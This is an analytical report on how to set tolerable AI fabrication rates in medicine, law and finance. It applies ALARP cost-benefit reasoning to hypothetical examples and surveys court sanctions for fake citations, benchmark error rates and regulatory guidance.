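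A single threshold for the overall fabrication rate may not be enough. In their foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs write that they considered how each recommendation would affect everyone, not only the majority. Applying that principle to fabrication would mean setting separate thresholds for groups such as children or people who speak little English, and lengthening the first stage to collect enough cases from each group.

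The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), which sets out first steps for each. That day, the MHRA also opened applications for the next phase of its AI Airlock, the programme that tested SmartGuideline. The new phase will focus on monitoring after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting the recommendations did not change the law, so the existing device regulations still apply.

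### A letter, a note and a dose

None of these schemes provides a number, but ALARP can at least show how much the acceptable rate should differ between uses. In an example with invented figures, an AI might produce a million appointment letters, a million consultation notes and a million dose recommendations a year. A doctor reviews the notes and doses, but nobody reads the letters before they go out.

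| | Letter | Note | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major fabrications | 1,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that people miss | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a missed one causes serious harm | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Serious harms a year | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Rate of major fabrication that would cause one serious harm a year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

As the last row shows, a single limit for "AI in medicine" would be misleading. The tolerable rate for a note is 50 times the rate for a dose. It is also higher than the rate for a letter because a doctor reads the notes, even though letters seem more trivial.

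The main danger in the letters is a wrong date or clinic that delays a diagnosis. Simple software can check each letter against the booking system. If it cost 1p a letter and caught 95% of these errors, the hospital would spend £10,000 to avert £190,000 of harm, using the earlier value of £200,000 per serious harm. This check is compulsory on any view. Paying someone £1 to read each letter would cost £1 million to avert at most £200,000 of harm. That ratio of 5 exceeds the factor of 2 that HSE suggested for low risks to the public, so the hospital could omit this check. But if nearly all the harm came from the 2% of letters about urgent referrals, having someone read only those would cost £20,000 and would be compulsory.

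A note can be checked against its recording. If an automated comparison cost 20p a note and caught half of the major fabrications that doctors miss, the hospital would spend £200,000 to avert £1 million of harm, and would have to do it. Having a second clinician listen to each recording might cost £10 a note, or £10 million in total. Even if the clinician caught every major fabrication, this would avert only £2 million of harm. The cost would be five times the benefit, so at a factor of 2 or 3 the hospital could decline.

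Dose recommendations are different because cost may not matter at first. Suppose one serious harm in ten is fatal, so that a million recommendations lead to five deaths. A patient with diabetes who received a new insulin recommendation every week would get about 50 a year and face a yearly risk of death from them of about 1 in 4,000. That is above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, so the hospital would have to reduce the risk or stop using the recommendations, whatever the cost.

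Software that compares each dose with the patient's weight, kidney function and usual range could reduce the risk. If it caught 80% of the errors that doctors miss, the patient's risk would fall to 1 in 20,000, near the top of the middle band, where cost counts only a little. A pharmacist's check at £5 a dose that caught 80% of the remaining errors would cost £5 million and avert eight serious harms, a benefit worth £1.6 million. The cost would be about 3 times the benefit, well below the factor of 10 that HSE suggested for high risks, so the hospital would have to pay for the pharmacist as well. Together the two checks would reduce the patient's risk to about 1 in 100,000.

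If the same system advised patients at home, with no doctor, pharmacist or dose-checking software, the yearly risk to this patient would be about 1 in 800. Without added checks, the model would have to make fewer than a twelfth as many dosing errors to get below HSE's upper limit.

A strict upper limit could also keep out a tool that is safer than current care. If doctors who worked without AI caused 80 serious harms per million doses, refusing a system that caused 50 would leave patients worse off. HSE allows an activity in the unacceptable band to continue for exceptional reasons, and a proven improvement on existing care would be a good candidate. But to make that case, the hospital would need to measure its doctors' own dosing errors reliably and explain why it could not add the dose-checking software, which would prevent far more harm than switching to AI alone.

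## What rate could legal work accept?

In legal work, the tolerable fabrication rate depends as much on how much work it takes to find an error as on how much harm the error could do, whereas in medicine it depends mainly on the harm. The work needed to find a legal error varies enormously.

An AI system may cite a case that doesn't exist, which anyone with a legal database can discover in minutes. It may cite a real case but misdescribe it, and then somebody has to read the case to notice. Or it may describe a real case accurately and still get the law wrong, for instance because a higher court has since overruled the decision. Finding that out can take hours of research.

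*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should measure whether the cited source supports the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings, not just whether the source exists. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on Chinese law, scores invented sources, misapplied sources and doctrinal errors separately.

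Subtler errors seem to be becoming more common. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a US federal appeals court observed that fabrications now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The court listed 21 errors in one reply brief, 16 of them fabricated quotations, and every one concerned a real case or the court record. AI can also fabricate the facts of a case. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

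### From Mata to LNU v. Blanche

In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023), lawyers for an injured passenger suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

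England's leading decision on fabricated citations is *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025). The claimant's lawyers cited five fictitious cases, which the solicitors called "cosmetic errors", according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). The judge could not establish whether AI was responsible, but he referred the lawyers to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs.

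The case returned to court in June 2025, together with a second one that involved fictitious citations. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check its accuracy. Possible sanctions include a costs order, striking out the case, referral to a regulator and contempt proceedings. The court did not start contempt proceedings against the two lawyers, but New Law Journal (2025) reported that it warned law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers. They must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone understands these duties, and courts will ask in future whether they have.

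The fullest account of what lawyers must check is in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Two immigration lawyers represented a family seeking asylum. Law graduates not yet qualified as lawyers wrote the firm's briefs, and no qualified lawyer read the cited cases. The opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to real cases that didn't contain them. The lawyers blamed typing errors and denied using AI, but later conceded that their staff had probably used it.

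The Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It punished them for signing and filing a false brief, not for using AI. In its view, doing so breaks the rules whether a machine or a person made the mistake, and a lawyer has to read every authority the brief cites. The family had won its appeal, so the penalty did not depend on harm to the client.

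### Is a low error rate an excuse?

No court appears to have accepted any rate of fabrication. The clearest attempt to defend one came in a New York foreclosure case, *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (Fisher, 2026). A lawyer whose five filings contained at least 23 invented cases estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court said that even if this was true, it was "simply unacceptable by any measure of candor". At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have no citation errors only 12% of the time, assuming errors occur independently.

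Lawyers have also argued that their false citations didn't matter. When the New York lawyer said that his were not important to the main issues, the judges replied, "They are important to us", according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the argument by the lawyers in *LNU* that the disputed points would not have decided the case. It doesn't help if the invented case stands for a correct legal principle, because the opponent and the court still waste time looking for it.

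But the number of errors can affect the penalty. Fisher lists it among the relevant factors, along with remorse and whether the lawyer carried on after a warning. In *Dec v. Mullin* (published by FindLaw), the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, found two invented cases and an invented quotation in a brief. The lawyer apologised and said she had never used AI. The court believed her, partly because the errors were few and mostly concerned an undisputed point, and only admonished her.

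| Case | Errors | Lawyer's response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | At least 6 invented cases | Filed fake copies of the decisions | $5,000, shared with the firm |
| *LeTennier* (2026) | At least 23 invented cases | Added more after the opponent objected | $5,000 |
| *Fletcher* (2026) | 16 fabricated quotations, 5 other misstatements | Misled the court about the cause | $2,500 |
| *Dec* (2026) | 2 invented cases, 1 invented quotation | Apologised | Admonishment |
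| *LNU* (2026) | 2 invented cases, several false quotations and descriptions | Blamed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

Courts seem to give more weight to a lawyer's candour than to the number of invented citations. The briefs in *Dec* and *LNU* each contained two invented cases, but only the lawyers in *LNU* lost the right to appear. In April 2026 a California judge declined to sanction a lawyer over one allegedly invented citation because the lawyer had promptly corrected it, according to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026).

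Courts tolerate ordinary slips. The Ninth Circuit said that not every minor typing error in a citation breaks the rules. A crude accuracy score would count both a wrong page number and an invented case as errors, so an acceptance threshold for legal work should separate the two.

### A count of discovered cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI fabrications. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

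The whole database had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so it has grown by about five a day since then. More lawyers may be using AI tools, and judges may be looking harder for fabrications, so this growth doesn't show that the tools are getting worse.

The count can't be turned into a fabrication rate because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The 361 entries for US lawyers in 2026 would be 0.36% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, or 0.036% of a million. The count also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. Opposing lawyers, who are supposed to catch errors, missed the invented cases in both *LNU* and *Dec*. In a Mississippi case described by the law firm Steptoe, both sides filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers.

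The database probably also overstates the share of errors that are invented cases, because those are the easiest to prove. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a small analysis of 342 entries, found that 91% of them involved invented cases or citations. A judge who finds a weak description of a real case may blame bad lawyering.

### Measured error rates

Researchers estimate error rates by putting the same questions to several systems. In 2024, general chatbots gave false answers to 58% to 88% of questions about US federal cases, according to a study cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Tools built for lawyers did better because they search a legal database before answering. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading tools of this kind in 2024 and found errors in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*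 (2026). These figures include misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

That definition matters because some vendors count only invented cases. The Ninth Circuit adopted Magesh and colleagues' objection that, under the vendors' definition, a tool could answer every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, and still count as free of hallucinations. Common errors in the study included presenting a rejected argument as the court's own conclusion.

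The tools have changed since 2024, but such errors persist. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer's staff used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, to draft a brief in a criminal appeal. The brief misquoted real cases and misdescribed their holdings, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*.

A more recent test, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), covers eight systems that the researchers built by combining two search methods with four language models. The systems answered 317 questions, some in English about the European Union's data protection regulation and others in French about a national civil code. The best system used keyword search with GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and the worst used a small Llama model.

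| | Claims with an error | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Best system, data protection | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Best system, civil code | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Worst system, data protection | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| Worst system, civil code | 17.9% | 45.8% |

The best system's answers on data protection contained about 18 claims each, so even a low error rate per claim meant that one in five answers contained an error.

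Changing the search method mattered as much as changing the model. When GPT-5 used a search by meaning instead of by keyword, the share of its data protection answers that contained an error rose from 20.1% to 36.2%. A law firm therefore can't infer a tool's reliability just from the model it uses.

The figures count claims that the reference material either contradicts or doesn't support. Das and colleagues also report a narrower measure that counts only contradicted claims. This rate should never be higher than the broader one, but for the best system on the civil code it is 16.6% of answers, compared with 8.3% on the broader measure. The two measures must rest on different judgments, so the 8.3% figure is somewhat suspect.

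Models that answer from memory are particularly weak on precedents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' mentions of precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8% of their mentions of statutes. This suggests that different types of citation need different thresholds.

None of these studies measured how often lawyers make the same mistakes on the same questions. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared people with models and found that people scored higher on legal research, where the models invented cases. But it rated the quality of answers instead of counting errors, and the models it tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old. Nobody can yet say whether errors in 8% or 20% of answers would be worse than a junior lawyer's error rate.

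### Looking up, reading and researching

ALARP is only an analogy in law, but it helps separate the checks a lawyer can never skip from those that depend on the case.

Suppose a lawyer's time costs £100 an hour. Looking up a citation takes three minutes, reading the case takes 45 minutes, and researching the point afresh takes five hours. Suppose also that 1% of the AI system's citations are invented, 3% misdescribe a real case and 5% support a statement that is wrong for some other reason. An invented case does £5,000 of harm wherever it appears, because it wastes the time of the opponent and the court. The other errors do £20,000 of harm on a point that decides the case and £200 on a side issue. All these figures are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that each check catches every error it is meant to catch.

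| Check | Cost per citation | Cost ÷ benefit, decisive point | Cost ÷ benefit, side issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the case | £5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Read the case | £75 | 0.13 | 12.5 |
| Research the point afresh | £500 | 0.5 | 50 |

Looking up the case is worth ten times its cost. With a disproportion factor of 2, a lawyer could skip the lookup only if fewer than one citation in 2,000 were invented. By the rule of three, somebody would have to look up about 6,000 citations and find none invented to show this. If software did the lookup for 10p, the limit would fall to one in 100,000. In *Dec*, the court pointed out that checking citations is "easier now than ever" and that lawyers can already submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis to do it.

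A lookup can catch invented cases before filing, so the tolerable rate in a filed document is close to zero, however good the model is. The only invented cases left are those the lookup misses. If a system invented 1% of its citations and the lookup missed one in 100 of those, one citation in every 10,000 would be invented, or one per 500 briefs with 20 citations each.

On a side issue, the lawyer could skip reading the case by this calculation, since 12.5 is above even the factor of 10 that HSE suggested for high risks, but the courts would not excuse it. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because under ALARP established good practice comes before any calculation, and reading what one cites is established good practice. A lawyer who thinks that a side issue isn't worth £75 of reading can also delete the citation.

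Reading every cited case won't reveal a later decision that the draft leaves out, so finding one takes fresh research. That research is clearly worth £500 on a decisive point, but on a side issue it would cost 50 times its benefit. A lawyer could tolerate a small share of wrong statements on side issues, provided that they have read the cited cases and have no particular reason for doubt.

Cost matters more in work that never reaches a court. Suppose a company buys 5,000 shops and an AI system summarises their leases. Reading every lease in full, also at £75 each, would cost £375,000. If 3% of the summaries contained a mistake that cost £200, the reading would prevent £30,000 of harm. The law firm could reasonably read the largest leases, sample the rest and tell the client what it had done. A 3% rate would be tolerable here, although it would be disastrous for citations in a brief.

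### Rules for AI-assisted filings

Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. One US state changed its court rules in 2026 so that filers must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. A federal court in Texas requires litigants to disclose AI use, as a case in the *AI sanction cases archive* (2025) shows. The appeals court in *Fletcher* considered making everyone certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text. It dropped the idea after receiving 13 public comments. Many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy.

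A duty to verify citations is more useful than a duty to disclose AI use. Disclosure doesn't catch errors, and the person who signs a filing may not know that AI was used. The lawyers in *LNU* said that their firm prohibited AI, but their staff had probably used it anyway. A duty to verify would have covered the staff's drafts too.

Regulators can also keep an AI system from doing the riskiest task. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system cannot propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of fabrication high. It needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work.

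In ALARP terms, leaving out case law removes a large risk for little sacrifice, because few claims over an unpaid invoice depend on precedent. The system could still get the amount or date of a debt wrong, but the client can check both against the invoice. The same restriction would make a tool for appeal lawyers nearly useless.

### People without a lawyer

Someone who can't afford a lawyer may get no legal help without AI. Fisher recognised that AI could improve access to justice, especially in rural areas, in the same opinion that fined a lawyer for misusing it. A strict limit on fabrication could leave such people worse off.

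Suppose 1,000 tenants each have a valid defence against eviction. On their own, 200 would use it successfully. With an AI tool, 500 would, but another 100 would lose because of a fabrication. Banning the tool would prevent those 100 failures but leave 300 more tenants evicted. That is a good argument for allowing the tool, but not for leaving it as it is. A check that cost £1 per tenant and prevented half of the failures would cost the developer £1,000 and save 50 homes, and no disproportion factor would justify leaving it out.

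The error rate for people without a lawyer is probably higher than tests with lawyers' questions suggest. Das and colleagues found that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer errors than those typical of citizens or officials. They also tested 142 questions written by legal experts, and those containing a false assumption produced high error rates. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, the most worrying outcome for people without a lawyer, and probably the most likely, is that the model accepts their misunderstanding of the law. It then builds a case on that mistake, possibly with only real citations.

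Courts have been gentler with litigants who have no lawyer. In the Texas case, the judge declined to sanction a man who had not disclosed his use of AI, because he was representing himself and had not been warned before. But the other side still has to pay someone to search for cases that don't exist, and Elrod notes that another federal court made a self-represented litigant cover those costs.

It would make more sense to put most of the checking duty on the developer. A tenant can look up a case name in a free database but may not be able to judge whether the case applies. A developer can check every citation automatically before the user sees it, and can design the tool to question the user's assumptions before drafting. Where the tool can't establish a deadline or the right court, it should refer the user to an advice centre, because getting either wrong could lose the case before anyone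 reads the citations.

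## What rate could finance accept?

Financial regulators don't use ALARP, so a bank that accepts some error in its models does not have to show that the cost of removing it would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But banks and auditors have tolerated measured amounts of error for decades, and auditors choose an acceptable error rate before they start testing. Most of the harm from errors in finance is financial, so it is easier to compare with the cost of a check than harm in medicine is.

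### Model risk management

Banks rely on statistical models they know to be imperfect, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, described how US banks should limit the damage when a model is wrong or somebody misuses it. The more harm a failure could do, the more scrutiny the model should get. Staff with no stake in the outcome should check whether it performs as intended. If its results consistently fall outside the bank's "predetermined thresholds of acceptability", the bank should adjust or rebuild it. A bank can also restrict what staff use the model for, and its board must keep overall model risk within the bank's tolerance.

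These thresholds work much like an acceptance threshold for fabrication, and each bank chooses its own, but a credit model's errors are easier to detect. If the model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 420 do, the bank learns just by waiting that the model was too optimistic. A false profit figure in an AI summary may never come to light unless somebody compares it with the company's accounts.

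SR 11-7 arguably never covered most AI systems that write text, because it defined a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates". A footnote said only that banks should also rigorously control their more qualitative methods.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Its attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, bases scrutiny on a model's "materiality", which depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on its output. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and monitor its performance. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

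The new guidance excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. In July the agencies were still planning that request, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA.

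Britain has taken the opposite approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). They apply to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative output, so the principles can cover a system that writes text. In April 2026 two senior Bank officials, Breeden and Woods, wrote to the Chancellor about AI. Financial Institutions News reports that they see SS1/23 as applying to any technology but deliberately including factors relevant to AI.

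The PRA made minor amendments to SS1/23 that month. It also began expecting the same banks to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23, according to the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026). Neither change set an error rate for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live expectation "with enforcement bite", so a large British bank has less freedom than an American one to leave a text-writing system out of its model controls.

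### How auditors set a tolerable error rate

Auditing has the closest existing counterpart to a tolerable fabrication rate. Under International Standard on Auditing 530, an auditor can test a company's internal controls on a sample of transactions. If a control requires a manager to approve every payment, for example, a payment without approval is a "deviation". The auditor decides in advance what rate of deviation is tolerable, then tests whether the true rate is likely to be below it.

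Suppose the auditor chooses a tolerable rate of 5%, examines 60 payments and finds that a manager approved them all. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the true rate of unapproved payments. The exact figure, from (1 − p)^60 = 0.05, is about 4.9%, just below the tolerable rate. If one of the 60 payments lacked approval, the upper limit would be about 7.7% and the control would fail the test. To allow for one deviation, the auditor would have to plan a sample of 93.

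The standard does not fix the rate at 5%, and an auditor who intends to rely heavily on a control should choose a lower one. If the control fails, the auditor can rely on it less and examine more of the payments directly. The auditor must also investigate what caused each deviation, because a deviation caused by a manager's holiday has very different implications from one caused by a deliberate attempt to avoid approval.

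A bank could test AI summaries of loan applications in the same way. It would define a deviation as a summary that contains a major fabrication, choose a tolerable rate, and check a random sample against the original applications. If the summaries failed the test, loan officers would go back to reading the applications. This procedure has a stated unit, a limit set in advance, an allowance for sampling error and a consequence for failing, which published fabrication rates tend to lack.

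But the 5% rate for missing approvals can't be applied directly to major fabrications, because a payment made without approval is usually still correct. If 5% of payments lacked approval and 2% of those were wrong, only one payment in 1,000 would be both unapproved and wrong. A 5% rate of major fabrication would mean 50 seriously false summaries in 1,000. To have the same assurance that the rate of major fabrication is no higher than one in 1,000, the bank would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find none with a major fabrication.

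The auditor also has other evidence, such as bank statements and letters from customers, while a loan officer may have only the summary. The auditor usually tests a year that has ended, but the bank wants to know about next year's summaries, which a different version of the model may write.

A count of deviations also ignores their size. Suppose an AI system copies 1,000 figures from company accounts and gets ten wrong, nine by £100 and one by £5 million. The error rate is 1%, but nearly all the risk comes from one figure. When auditors test the accounts themselves, they use a separate monetary limit, called "tolerable misstatement". A bank could likewise limit both the number of wrong figures and the total size of the errors.

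### Impact tolerances

British financial regulators also require firms to identify their important services, such as letting customers make payments, and to set an "impact tolerance" for each in advance. This is the longest disruption that customers or the financial system could bear, and firms can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances even in severe but plausible circumstances.

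This approach partly suits AI because it assumes that failures will happen and makes the firm prepare for them. A bank could decide how quickly it must be able to switch off a faulty chatbot and put customers through to staff. But customers may believe a false answer for months, whereas they notice at once when payments stop.

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 20,000 questions a day, and an update raises its rate of major fabrication from 0.1% to 1%. Customers get 180 additional major fabrications a day. If the bank takes ten days to notice and another four hours to switch the chatbot off, customers get 1,800 of these before the bank notices and only 30 afterwards. A tolerance measured from when the bank discovered the fault would miss nearly all the harm. The limit should cover the total number of fabrications since the fault began, which would give the bank a reason to look for faults sooner.

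### What financial regulators expect

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision of firms and its AI testing programmes. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover the treatment of customers, governance, and resilience to disruption. The FCA published them after firms complained that they didn't know how the existing rules applied to AI.

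EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the examples add no new requirements. Firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others, so a bank could not excuse a false answer by blaming the model's developer. The FCA says reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses. If firms complied, the regulator could learn about some serious fabrications before they caused a loss.

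The FCA's existing Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This standard is demanding for advice but vague for fabrication, because it doesn't say how many customers may get a wrong answer before the outcome stops being good. As in medicine, the average error rate could be low while the rate for one group is high, and the FCA's examples include testing results across different groups of customers.

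General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap because the FCA says they fall outside its remit, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under it. The FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. About four in five of the less experienced had used AI for investment help, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought that financial information from AI was regulated. The FCA has asked chatbot providers for clear disclaimers, but these don't make the answers more accurate.

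A very strict limit for regulated firms could therefore lead to savers getting more wrong answers. Sizeland (2026), in *Confident, but inaccurate*, argues on behalf of the trade body Pensions UK that savers will keep using unregulated AI for major decisions if they have no reliable and accessible alternative. Suppose a pension provider's tool gives seriously wrong answers to 1% of questions and a general chatbot to 5%. If the provider withdrew its tool because it could not meet a 0.5% limit, and 30% of its users switched to the chatbot, those users would get seriously wrong answers to 1.5% of the original number of questions, compared with 1% for all users before.

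The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, that generative AI models can misstate rules or give inaccurate data about clients and markets. It suggested that firms log prompts and responses, and that people review the responses and check them regularly for errors. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and on communications with the public apply whether a person or an AI system writes the text.

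Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission was more specific. Its November 2024 circular classed the use of AI language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and expected a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reached the user. A year later, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that would have firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Rating each use is more helpful for managing fabrication than rating a model by its size or type, because the same model might draft both an internal note and a customer's pension forecast.

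In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, doubted that human checking should carry so much weight and suggested that overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The experiments on automation bias support their doubts about human checking. But accountability works only if the accountable manager knows the error rate, so it is no substitute for measuring how many errors reviewers miss.

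Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to take enforcement action over failings in the use of AI that it has detected at more than 200 firms. That number covers failings in general, so it doesn't show how often AI fabricates. In an early American case, in March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for misleading claims about their own use of AI, not for fabrications by AI.

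### Error rates on financial documents

The best-known tests of AI on financial documents are already old. In FinanceBench, published in 2023, GPT-4 Turbo with a search system wrongly answered or declined to answer 81% of a sample of 150 questions about public companies. In a 2025 test by the benchmarking firm Vals AI, models worked as agents on 537 questions of the kind financial analysts research. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right.

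Neither result is a good estimate of current performance, because newer models should do considerably better, and neither is a fabrication rate. FinanceBench's 81% combines wrong answers with refusals, but an analyst who gets no answer will look the figure up, while one who gets a wrong answer may trade on it. The combined figure would be the same for a system that gave 1% wrong answers and 80% refusals, which would be useless but fairly safe, as for one with those rates reversed, which would be dangerous.

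Better evidence could come from the FCA's AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI under the regulator's supervision. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms and promised an evaluation report after about 12 months.

Errors in financial documents can be easier to detect than errors in medical notes because many of the figures must agree with one another. Assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, and the four quarters of revenue must add up to the year's total. If an AI summary gives assets of £500 million, liabilities of £320 million and equity of £210 million, software can detect an error without seeing the original accounts. This check cannot detect a false explanation for a fall in profits, or a set of invented figures that happen to add up. Evaluators should therefore measure error rates for figures and explanations separately, because consistency checks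 catch many errors in figures but hardly any in explanations.

### A summary, a recommendation and a filing

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the document is for. Suppose a bank uses AI to draft internal research summaries, recommendations to customers and regulatory filings. People already review the summaries and filings, but the recommendations go straight to customers, who rarely notice a fabrication. The bank is considering a further check that would catch 80% of the major fabrications that people now miss. The figures in this example are invented.

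| | Research summary | Customer recommendation | Regulatory filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a major fabrication | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Share that people miss | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| Average loss from a missed one | £500 | £3,000 | £20 million |
| Expected loss per document | £2 | £54 | £100,000 |
| Cost of the further check | £8 | £8 | £5,000 |
| Cost ÷ benefit | 5 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Fabrication rate at which the check would just pay for itself | 10% | 0.37% | 0.6% |

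Checking the summaries costs five times what it saves, so the bank could reasonably skip the check and accept a 2% fabrication rate. For recommendations without the check, 2% is more than five times the acceptable rate. This is because analysts notice most of the errors in the summaries and lose little from the rest, while customers notice few of the errors in recommendations and lose more from those they miss.

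This tolerance applies only while the summaries stay internal. If an adviser pastes one into a letter to a customer, the customer bears any loss from a fabrication in it. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk, and suggests that banks analyse the new use and review their controls. As a simple precaution, banks could label each summary as unchecked and require the further check before sending any of it outside the bank.

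A filing is more like a court brief. In the United States, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify a public company's annual and quarterly reports, and neither could defend a material false figure on the grounds that only 0.6% of filings contain one. The bank can use the calculation to justify paying for a check, but not to excuse itself from a legal accuracy requirement. It should use software to trace every figure in a filing to its accounting records. It could then reserve expensive human review for explanations and forecasts, which software can't trace in the same way.

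### Does compensation justify a looser limit?

A good reason to tolerate more errors in finance than in medicine is that a bank can repay a lost £3,000 with interest, whereas no payment reverses a fatal drug error. This reason applies only when customers get their money back. If a bank charges a wrong fee because of an AI error, finds the error itself a week later and refunds everyone, the lasting harm is small. The bank might reasonably accept a higher rate of such errors than of errors in pension advice, where a customer may discover the loss 20 years later.

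Relying on customers to complain also weakens the firm's reason to prevent errors. In the example above, the £8 check prevents £43.20 of loss per recommendation. If only one in ten customers who lost money claimed it back, the check would save the bank £4.32 in compensation, so a bank that considered only its own costs would not spend £8 on it. A regulator should therefore count the whole loss, including the part customers don't claim back.

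Customers can also misunderstand their rights, so people who care about protection may be using AI tools that don't offer any. An FCA-commissioned survey asked 5,026 consumers about someone who had acted on investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool, and only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route to recourse. Yet consumers said that protection if something goes wrong (32%) and evidence of accuracy (30%) would matter most in deciding whether to adopt AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a law firm's summary of an FCA review of AI.

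Even a firm that accepts liability may be unable to pay. Standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover for losses from generative AI, according to a report cited in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The gaps matter most when one error affects many customers. A firm that could easily refund £3,000 each to 20 people might fail if it had to refund 200,000, a total of £600 million.

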